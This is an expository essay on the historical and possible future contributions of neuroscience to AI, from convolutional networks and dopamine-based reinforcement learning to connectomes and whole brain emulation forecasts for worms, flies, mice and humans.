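The x's are the inputs, the w's are weights that set how much each input counts, b shifts the firing threshold, and f is a simple function that turns the sum into an output. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 could learn its weights from examples. Developers train networks with many layers using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and became popular after 1986. Backpropagation came from calculus, and neuroscientists still do not know whether the brain does anything similar.

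### Convolutional networks

Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells", which responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex cells", which responded to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

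The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an image-recognition network, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer detects the same small pattern at every position in the image, and the next responds if the pattern appears anywhere nearby. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. AlexNet has the same basic design.

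A convolutional network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. Connecting each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image to each of 784 units takes about 615,000 weights, but a 5-by-5 filter that the network reuses at every position takes only 25. AI researchers borrowed the wiring plan from the cat's visual cortex. They added the reuse themselves, since a brain has no obvious way to copy one neuron's connections to all the others, and they also supplied the training method.

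### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The idea came from psychologists' work on animals. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from a reward only to the extent that it surprises them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto adapted this idea for AI in the early 1980s, and in 1988 Sutton published a general method called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come, and after each step it calculates

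prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves V(now) a little in the direction of the error.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the errors are:

| Stage | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
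|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 1 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, with the juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dropped below its usual rate if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that temporal-difference learning accounts for this pattern.

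In this case psychology helped AI, and AI theory then helped neuroscience. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) says that both animal behaviour and neural activity inspired reinforcement learning. The dopamine explanation came nine years after Sutton's method, so the dates support the claim about behaviour much better than the one about neural activity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, said that Sutton had invented the method separately.

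### How much AI has borrowed since

In 2013 DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It stored its past moves and trained on them repeatedly, much as the brain's hippocampus replays past experience. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, calls the program perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. The similarity to the brain may have encouraged DeepMind to use this training technique, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already published it in 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats.

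Credit is also hard to assign for other methods, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* traces dropout to the randomness of real neurons. The researchers who introduced dropout also compared it to sexual reproduction, which keeps genes from relying too heavily on particular other genes.

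The most important disputed case is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model weigh each word against the others in a text. Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. Marblestone, one of the paper's 27 authors, writes in an essay that the Transformer, an attention-based network, owes little to the brain. Attention entered language AI around 2014 as a way for translation programs to look back at the original sentence, which supports Marblestone's view.

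Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about nine-tenths of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers found the better balance by fitting curves to training runs. If neuroscience did not contribute to the Transformer either, ideas borrowed from it during this period account for at most roughly a tenth of the gain. This limit excludes older borrowings, because the models of 2012 were already neural networks.

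Neuroscientists have much more data than Hubel and Wiesel had, but AI researchers have not borrowed proportionally more ideas from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues report that exchange between the fields is "far less common than in the past" and often relies on decades-old findings. They blame a shortage of researchers trained in both fields and want more investment in training them. Early experiments may also have revealed the simplest and most useful principles, so that each new one takes more work to find.

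Brain data can still improve an AI system directly. Marblestone mentions that Joel Dapello placed a model of the primary visual cortex in front of an image-recognition network and improved some of its results. In 2025 Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva reported that speech models did better on several tests of meaning after being fine-tuned on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. These scans do not distinguish individual neurons, so the result does not depend on the advances in neural recording and connectomics. Both gains were on particular tasks and were much smaller than the effect convolutional networks had on computer vision.

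### The case for more borrowing

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in a 2017 review that neuroscience can help AI by suggesting new algorithms and by supporting ones that engineers already have. If an engineer's method turns up in the brain, it is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and a company has more reason to keep working on it. This support could speed up AI even if neuroscientists never supplied another original idea. Temporal-difference learning is the best example, because the dopamine findings gave AI researchers a reason to take it seriously.

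Zador and colleagues focus on abilities that animals have and AI lacks. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They suggest starting with the senses and movements of simple animals, and expect the later step from there to human intelligence to be much smaller. AI has since gone from holding conversations to solving famous mathematics problems without following this route, so it is not the only way to make progress, but it may still matter for robots.

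They also compare energy use. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, nearly 300 times less. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it leaves out how evolution shaped the brain before birth, and because many people can use the same trained model. Even so, it shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible.

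Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. Language models mostly learn from one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token. He suggests that the brain evolved many signals that switch on at different ages and teach different regions different things.

He bases much of this on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with little knowledge and applies a fairly uniform method to whatever input it receives. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed at birth and provides rewards and reflexes.

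Byrnes also proposes how the brain connects fixed instincts to concepts that evolution could not have specified in advance. Suppose the steering subsystem makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the flinch from activity in the learning subsystem. Because that subsystem has developed a concept of spiders, the circuits also predict a flinch when someone merely says there is a spider on the person's back. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each predicting a different innate response.

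A uniform cortex would be encouraging for anyone hoping to learn AI design from the brain, because researchers would need to discover one learning method instead of understanding every region separately. Asterisk cites two findings as supporting evidence. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved instructions were there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that their brains use many separate teaching signals. Neither finding reveals the learning method, and Marblestone himself says that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details.

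The theory also gives less reason to expect faster AI than it may seem to. Marblestone told Patel that a powerful AI could probably do without most of the brain's reward functions, and that the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn how to give AI human-like social motives. Learning this could make AI safer without making it arrive sooner. Byrnes, however, expects language models to fall short of general intelligence and researchers to end up with a brain-like design. If he is right, knowledge of the cortex could matter a great deal.

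Brain maps may also arrive too late to speed up AI research. Marblestone thinks that a concerted effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars could map a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem and the brains of several other mammals within about ten years. He supports this work through his organisation, Convergent Research, whose main projects include E11 Bio. He accepts that the maps would make little difference if transformative AI arrived within a few years.

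### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The strongest opposition comes from Sutton, who had himself taken ideas from psychology. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research were general ones that could make use of growing computing power. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program and made quick gains, but simpler programs that relied on search or learning later did better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

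Developers improved language models by using more computing power and data, without needing to know how people produce sentences. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo told Stanford HAI that AI researchers get things to work by brute force and a great deal of computing power. He thinks they could still learn from the brain, which combines several kinds of circuit, while most AI systems rely on one.

Sutton's lesson allows some borrowing from biology, since convolution and reinforcement learning are general methods that improve with more computing. His argument counts against copying particular details, such as a hand-designed model of how people recognise objects. It would support using Byrnes's uniform learning method, if anyone could find it and it worked better than present methods.

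DeepMind originally aimed to use knowledge of the brain to improve AI, and Hassabis used to give talks with titles such as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". In a 2024 podcast for The Transmitter, the host remarked to the DeepMind researcher Kim Stachenfeld that the company had moved away from that aim. Marblestone recalls that when he asked AI companies to fund brain mapping seven or eight years ago, few were interested.

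Neuroscientists now commonly borrow from AI. They use convolutional networks to predict activity in the visual system, and Marblestone says they have no clearly better model. He thinks the best computational theories of the brain came largely from methods that had first worked in AI. On this evidence, AI progress currently speeds up brain research more than the reverse.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

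More data would help AI researchers only if neuroscientists could use it to work out how brains compute. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They chose it because, as Jonas says in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

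Engineers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. A simulation showed the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They simulated the chip for ten seconds as it started up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as behaviours.

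In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study brain damage to learn what a region does. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each affected two games and 186 affected only one. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any program can use, but someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude from these results that some were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

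| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | All the transistors are of one physical type |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | A few transistors seemed tuned to brightness | They had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
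| Infer which regions influence others | The registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

The methods found real structure, but Jonas and Kording could not reconstruct from it the cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs it and stores the result. They concluded that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient" for understanding the brain. Kording had predicted in 2011 that the bottleneck would shift from collecting data to interpreting it, and the experiment supports his prediction.

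A chip differs from a brain in ways that limit the conclusion. Engineers designed the chip, and it has little redundancy and performs one instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording acknowledge such differences but point out that many should make the chip easier to study. For example, it has one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. A more serious limitation is that the chip was only starting up games. They suggest that they would have learned much more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. Neuroscientists can seldom isolate a mental operation this way, although they can choose an animal's task much more freely than Jonas and Kording could choose the chip's.

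Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* considers how an engineer might do better, by identifying the chip's modules, describing each one and then using the connectome to combine the descriptions. Nobody knows what the corresponding modules of the brain are, or whether it has such a hierarchy. The experiment's simulation also depended on the chip's connectome. Wiring data can therefore be enough to reproduce a system but not to explain it, at least when researchers know exactly how each part behaves.

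Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem. Patel told Marblestone that a connectome might explain little about a brain, since AI researchers can see every weight in a language model and still cannot explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that researchers do understand a model in one useful sense, because they know its design, learning rule and training data. He wants neuroscientists to describe the brain in those terms instead of tracing how it represents particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. That description would be enough to help AI designers. But Patel pointed out that researchers know this much about a language model because they built it, not because they inspected its weights.

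### Whether neuroscience lacks data or theory

Several neuroscientists think a lack of theory is now the main obstacle. Jonas and Kording write that better theories would have been the most obvious help to them, because someone who knows that a chip contains adders can look for them. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Brown had already used a similar comparison to argue that neuroscience needs theories of how the brain's mechanisms work. Mario Senden, of Maastricht University, finds that neuroscience relies on specific explanations instead of unifying theories and seldom combines findings from different scales. György Buzsáki goes further, arguing that the terms researchers bring from psychology and AI may not fit the brain at all.

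The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) found that about half of the neuroscientists it surveyed saw their field becoming more fragmented, while about a quarter saw it becoming much more interconnected. One of them, Gregory Schwartz, welcomed some fragmentation because "we know so little" that the field needs unusual ideas. Respondents' priorities for the next ten years included both more precise recordings and better accounts of intelligence, so they still see a need for data.

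Marblestone gives good reasons to keep collecting brain data. Neuroscientists don't know whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to vision areas, or how many kinds of teaching signal the human brain uses. A connectome could answer many such questions at once, while answering them through separate experiments would take a very long time. He thinks it would provide many constraints that could rule out wrong theories. But someone still has to propose the right theory, and there is no sign that the rate of such proposals doubles every few years.

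### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster computers would not be enough for human-level AI, which also needs better software, and that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes long passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply.

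They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In an extract reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, so nobody can predict their timing from an exponential curve. A brain scan would not solve the problem, just as, in their comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

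AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out Allen's argument. Researchers could reach human-level AI by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that none of these would succeed by 2045 and that the complexity brake applied to AI research too. AI Impacts notes that he didn't measure how fast brain research or AI research was moving, or how far either had to go. Without those measurements, slow progress toward a distant goal does not by itself show that researchers will miss a particular date.

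Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or roughly 460 trillion bytes in total. Kurzweil estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. The rest must come from repetition and experience, and he thought the cortex repeats one kind of pattern recogniser about a billion times.

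Kurzweil's argument is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but a short design can still be hard to discover and understand. The program that defines and trains a language model is tiny compared with the model's billions of weights, yet the people who wrote it cannot fully explain what the weights do. The argument therefore makes it more plausible that engineers could build a simple system that learns, but it does not show that they would soon understand the brain.

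He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He expected brain research to supply methods that would speed up work in AI, though he acknowledged that much of that work had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". AI continued to progress that way. Developers created language models from scratch, the approach that Allen and Greaves thought was moving too slowly, and trained them with methods that drew little on new findings about the brain.

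Allen was more accurate than Kurzweil about neuroscience. Kurzweil had predicted a detailed understanding of every brain region by 2025, and neuroscientists are still far from it. But Allen was wrong that AI could not advance far without a deep understanding of cognition. In 2011, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* endorsed a reader's comment that identified this mistake, which said that Allen concentrated too much on replicating human intelligence. Human-level AI has not arrived, so Allen's claim about 2045 remains open, but the reason he gave for it is now much weaker.

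Cannon (2011) made a different objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can use scans to model and simulate systems they do not understand. If that worked for a human brain, better brain maps could lead to human-level AI without ever giving AI researchers a useful idea.

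## Emulating a brain in software

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A faithful emulation of a human brain would be human-level AI, and its owners could copy it or, with enough computing power, run it faster than the original brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI designed from scratch, because nobody could clearly measure how far AI research was from success. Emulation has a definite goal and requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. A forecaster can estimate the scanning and computing capacity needed to emulate a human brain, then extend the trend in each to estimate when it will be sufficient.

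Emulating a brain in software works only if researchers have few discoveries left to make. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but would not need to understand the brain as a whole. If the brain uses rhythms to combine ideas, for example, a correct model of its neurons would produce the same rhythms even if nobody knew what they were for.

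### Emulation and simulation

The roadmap describes a system by its state x, which changes according to a rule f and an input I, and by the output O that the state produces:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, but it can use any rule to produce them. An emulation also follows the original's rule, although it may represent the states differently. Because brains are noisy, an emulation only has to behave as the original might have with the same kind of noise, rather than match it moment by moment.

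Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

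An emulation can leave out fine details only if they make no important difference to what happens on larger scales. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. If brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do, emulation may be infeasible, because the model would have to include everything down to the smallest parts.

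### Computing needed at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail and estimated what emulating a human brain in real time would require at most of them. The table shows six of the levels. The years are when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier year comes from extending the trend for supercomputers, and the later one comes from extending the trend for ordinary computers. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

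| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044–2087 |
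| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048–2093 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. The roadmap concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. With $1 billion instead of $1 million, the level 5 dates become 2022 and 2049.

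The biggest machines of 2026 exceed the level 4 figure. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* puts JUPITER, a German machine, in the exascale class, at about 10^18 operations per second. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit operations per second, which is 1,500 times the level 4 requirement but only about a seventh of the level 5 requirement. Level 6 would take nearly 7,000 such machines. At 80 gigabytes per H100, Colossus 2 also has enough memory for about 15 brains at level 4.

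The earliest projected dates relied on computing prices falling faster than they have. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought AI chips with a peak of about 9 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the same money will buy 10^18 operations per second around 2032, roughly midway between the roadmap's two dates for level 4.

Peak speed also overstates how well the hardware would perform in practice. Schons estimates that a model with the simplest neurons would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and that the human model would still run slowly because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. But 20,000 GPUs is a small fraction of Colossus 2, so a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody has emulated a human brain at level 4.

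### The roundworm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest test of whether a wiring map and a fast enough computer are sufficient to emulate a brain. Researchers have had its connectome since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it forty years later. The worm has about 300 neurons, and a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons.

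OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body. The model's wiring comes from the real connectome, but researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated many of the others from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back.

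BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, connects a simulated worm's brain and body in a closed loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and a body with 96 muscles. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the rest according to their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The model worm moves towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag. This is one of many worm behaviours, which also include learning, sleeping and searching for mates.

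Both projects had to guess or fit so much because a connectome leaves most of a neuron's behaviour open. In a simple model, the voltage V of a neuron follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V0) + Σ wi si(t)

Here si is the signal arriving from neuron i, and wi is the strength of that connection, which is negative if the signal inhibits the receiving neuron. V0 is the resting voltage, and τ sets how fast the neuron returns to it. The connectome shows which neurons appear in the sum. It gives only indirect evidence about the strengths and signs of their connections and does not give τ or V0, so two worms with identical wiring could behave differently.

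A connectome can also omit some of the signals between neurons. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. Signals between the 23,433 pairs they measured often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells with which the releasing neuron has no synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

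The 1986 map is also a composite of five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps suggest that up to half of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for a model.

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn the dynamics from recordings. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the neural activity of 284 worms. The networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting about 0.7 seconds. Every doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. If that trend held, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. The result would be a simulation of neural activity, with no body or senses.

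### The fruit fly

The most successful model of a whole brain is of the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of about 127,000 simple spiking neurons. They set the strength of each connection to

strength = W × sign × number of synapses

The sign depended on each neuron's neurotransmitter, which a program had predicted from microscope images. The team used a single constant, W, for the whole brain and chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

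The model reproduced the neural activity behind feeding and antennal grooming. The team compared 164 of its predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. The model also showed that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Because the team fitted only one number in the model, these results are strong evidence that wiring determines much of how a fly's reflexes work.

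The test was easier than emulating a whole fly. Every model neuron was silent until a stimulus reached it, whereas a real brain is always active. The model left out learning, hunger and direct electrical connections between neurons. It also had no body, so it reproduced patterns of neural activity but not movements.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed what it said was a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain connected to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In a video, the simulated fly follows taste cues to a piece of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats.

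Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The team combined Shiu's model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands to the body. A few neurons stand in for the more than 1,000 that carry signals out of a real fly's brain. Two of them control steering and one controls forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual signals hardly affect behaviour, and the company calls them "decorative".

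In this demonstration the brain model selects among movements that other software can already produce. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. The control of movement that the model leaves out may be important. The Transmitter reports in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that a map published in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system connects with its body, and challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally.

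*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a different use of the map, an artificial neural network with the fly's wiring that made a simulated body start walking, walk straight and turn. This suggests that the wiring is a workable design for a controller. It is weaker evidence of how the fly's own neurons behave, because an artificial network need not share their properties.

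### Mouse cortex and the Human Brain Project

Nobody has a complete connectome of a mammal, so modellers have had to estimate the wiring. The neuroscientist Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed models of rodent cortex. In 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as a flagship research programme. It started in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and its most publicised goal was to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer.

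In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow focus. The project's leadership changed the following year, and it shifted towards building shared tools for neuroscience. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. By then it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a platform of data and software called EBRAINS, computers that imitate spiking neurons, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing for epilepsy surgery. It had not simulated a human brain in the way Markram had proposed.

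Blue Brain produced a model of 4.2 million neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Its neurons have realistic shapes and ion channels, but the team inferred the 14 billion synapses by placing the neurons in a virtual volume and connecting branches that came close together. Critics such as Yves Frégnac object that the resulting wiring is realistic only statistically.

| Model | Neurons | Measured | Assumed | Reproduced |
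|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex (Blue Brain, 2024) | 4.2 million | Cell types, shapes and electrical properties | Wiring, from which branches come close | Background activity and responses to whisker movement |
| Mouse visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) | 230,000 | Cell types, samples of connections, firing rates | Individual connections | Responses to moving stripes |
| Human cerebellum (Yamaura and colleagues, 2021) | 68 billion | Cell densities and layer thickness | Connection probabilities that fall with distance | Activity during an eye reflex |
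| Whole human brain (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | 86 billion | Brain scans | Individual connections | Brain-scan signals and ratings of pictures |

Billeh and colleagues, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, modelled about 52,000 mouse neurons in detail and used simpler model neurons for the surrounding tissue. They tuned the connections to match recordings from living mice. The model predicted some features of the wiring that other experiments later confirmed, but a 2023 study found that it did not match another kind of electrical signal until researchers changed the connections again.

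In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a neural network, without any wiring data, on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could predict how neurons would respond to new films. By the roadmap's definition this is a simulation. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand brains. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford group nonetheless plans to collect five years of data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, and mentions doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

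### Human-scale models

The two human-scale models in the table show that supercomputers can handle that many neurons. The model of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, ran on Japan's K computer 578 times slower than real time. The main test was a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's output neurons fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals, but many incorrect models could pass that test.

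Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used about 14,000 GPUs to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. They estimated the wiring from scans of one author's brain, in which each measurement covers a block of tissue three millimetres wide. Schons notes that the model's average neuron had only about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a human brain. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so simulating one day would have taken two to four months.

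The team fitted the model to brain scans made while the person looked at pictures and rated the emotions in them. The model's activity then correlated with the real scans at 0.75 across the cortex, and its predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.66. This is a fair result for a model of brain scans, but the signal from each block of tissue averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a match is almost no evidence that any single neuron behaves correctly.

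### Why data is the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Where hardware does limit large models, the problem is memory and the connections between chips. Attempts to model the roundworm's brain support the conclusion about data, since computing power has not been the obstacle to them for decades.

The conclusion depends on simple models of neurons being good enough. If an emulation has to track the chemistry inside cells (level 6), no computer in 2026 comes close to being able to emulate a human brain. Only experiments can settle which level is necessary, so the lack of data also makes the roadmap's computing forecast uncertain by a factor of millions.

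Different combinations of settings can produce the same activity in a network, so a model may fit every recording and still be wrong about the causes. More recordings of the same kind would not solve this, but researchers can tell the possibilities apart by switching neurons on or off and observing what changes. A fly brain with 140,000 neurons has about 20 billion ordered pairs to test. Pospisil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. If neurons without one have little direct effect on each other, about 2 million tests would be enough. The worm's neuropeptides are a reason to doubt that assumption, because they carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

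Physical limits prevent researchers from recording every neuron in a mouse or human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning to infer function from structure. Researchers would map the wiring and molecules of small animals' nervous systems, record and disturb neural activity in the same animals, and train a model to predict the activity from the structure. They would then apply the model to scans of larger brains. Holler and colleagues found encouraging evidence in mouse cortex, where a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But most worm neurons probably do not fire spikes as mammalian neurons do, so findings from worms may not apply to mammals. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

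### Whether emulation could come before other human-level AI

Schons expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or zebrafish larva, within three to eight years. The Allen Institute gives the same range and puts a human emulation a few decades away. If the small-animal work succeeds, Schons optimistically estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human budget also looks low, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

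By contrast, the updated version of Davidson's model puts human-level AI at about 2030. Even if AI takes more than a decade longer than that, it would probably still arrive before emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed AI overtaking emulation as a risk to their forecast. They were right that emulation's goal was easier to define, but AI developers could improve their systems without first measuring anything in a brain.

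Emulations of small animals could still arrive in time to contribute. They would show which biological details matter, and the Allen Institute suggests that brain models could help engineers design AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. But recent AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, so emulations are more likely to help modestly than to bring about human-level AI.

Advanced AI could shorten the path to emulation. AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, and it could also fit models, plan experiments and write software. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI systems capable of doing this research would greatly enlarge the field. But, as Schons objects, the speed of chemical processes would still limit many laboratory steps. If laboratory work took ten years of a 25-year project,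 for example, the project would still take ten years even if AI made everything else instantaneous.

Schons's objection is strong against AI that only speeds up analysis, but weaker against AI that could invent faster ways to scan tissue, run many laboratories in parallel, or work out that an emulation needs much less data than people think. AI that capable would probably already match or exceed human researchers, so the emulation it helped build would not be the first human-level AI.

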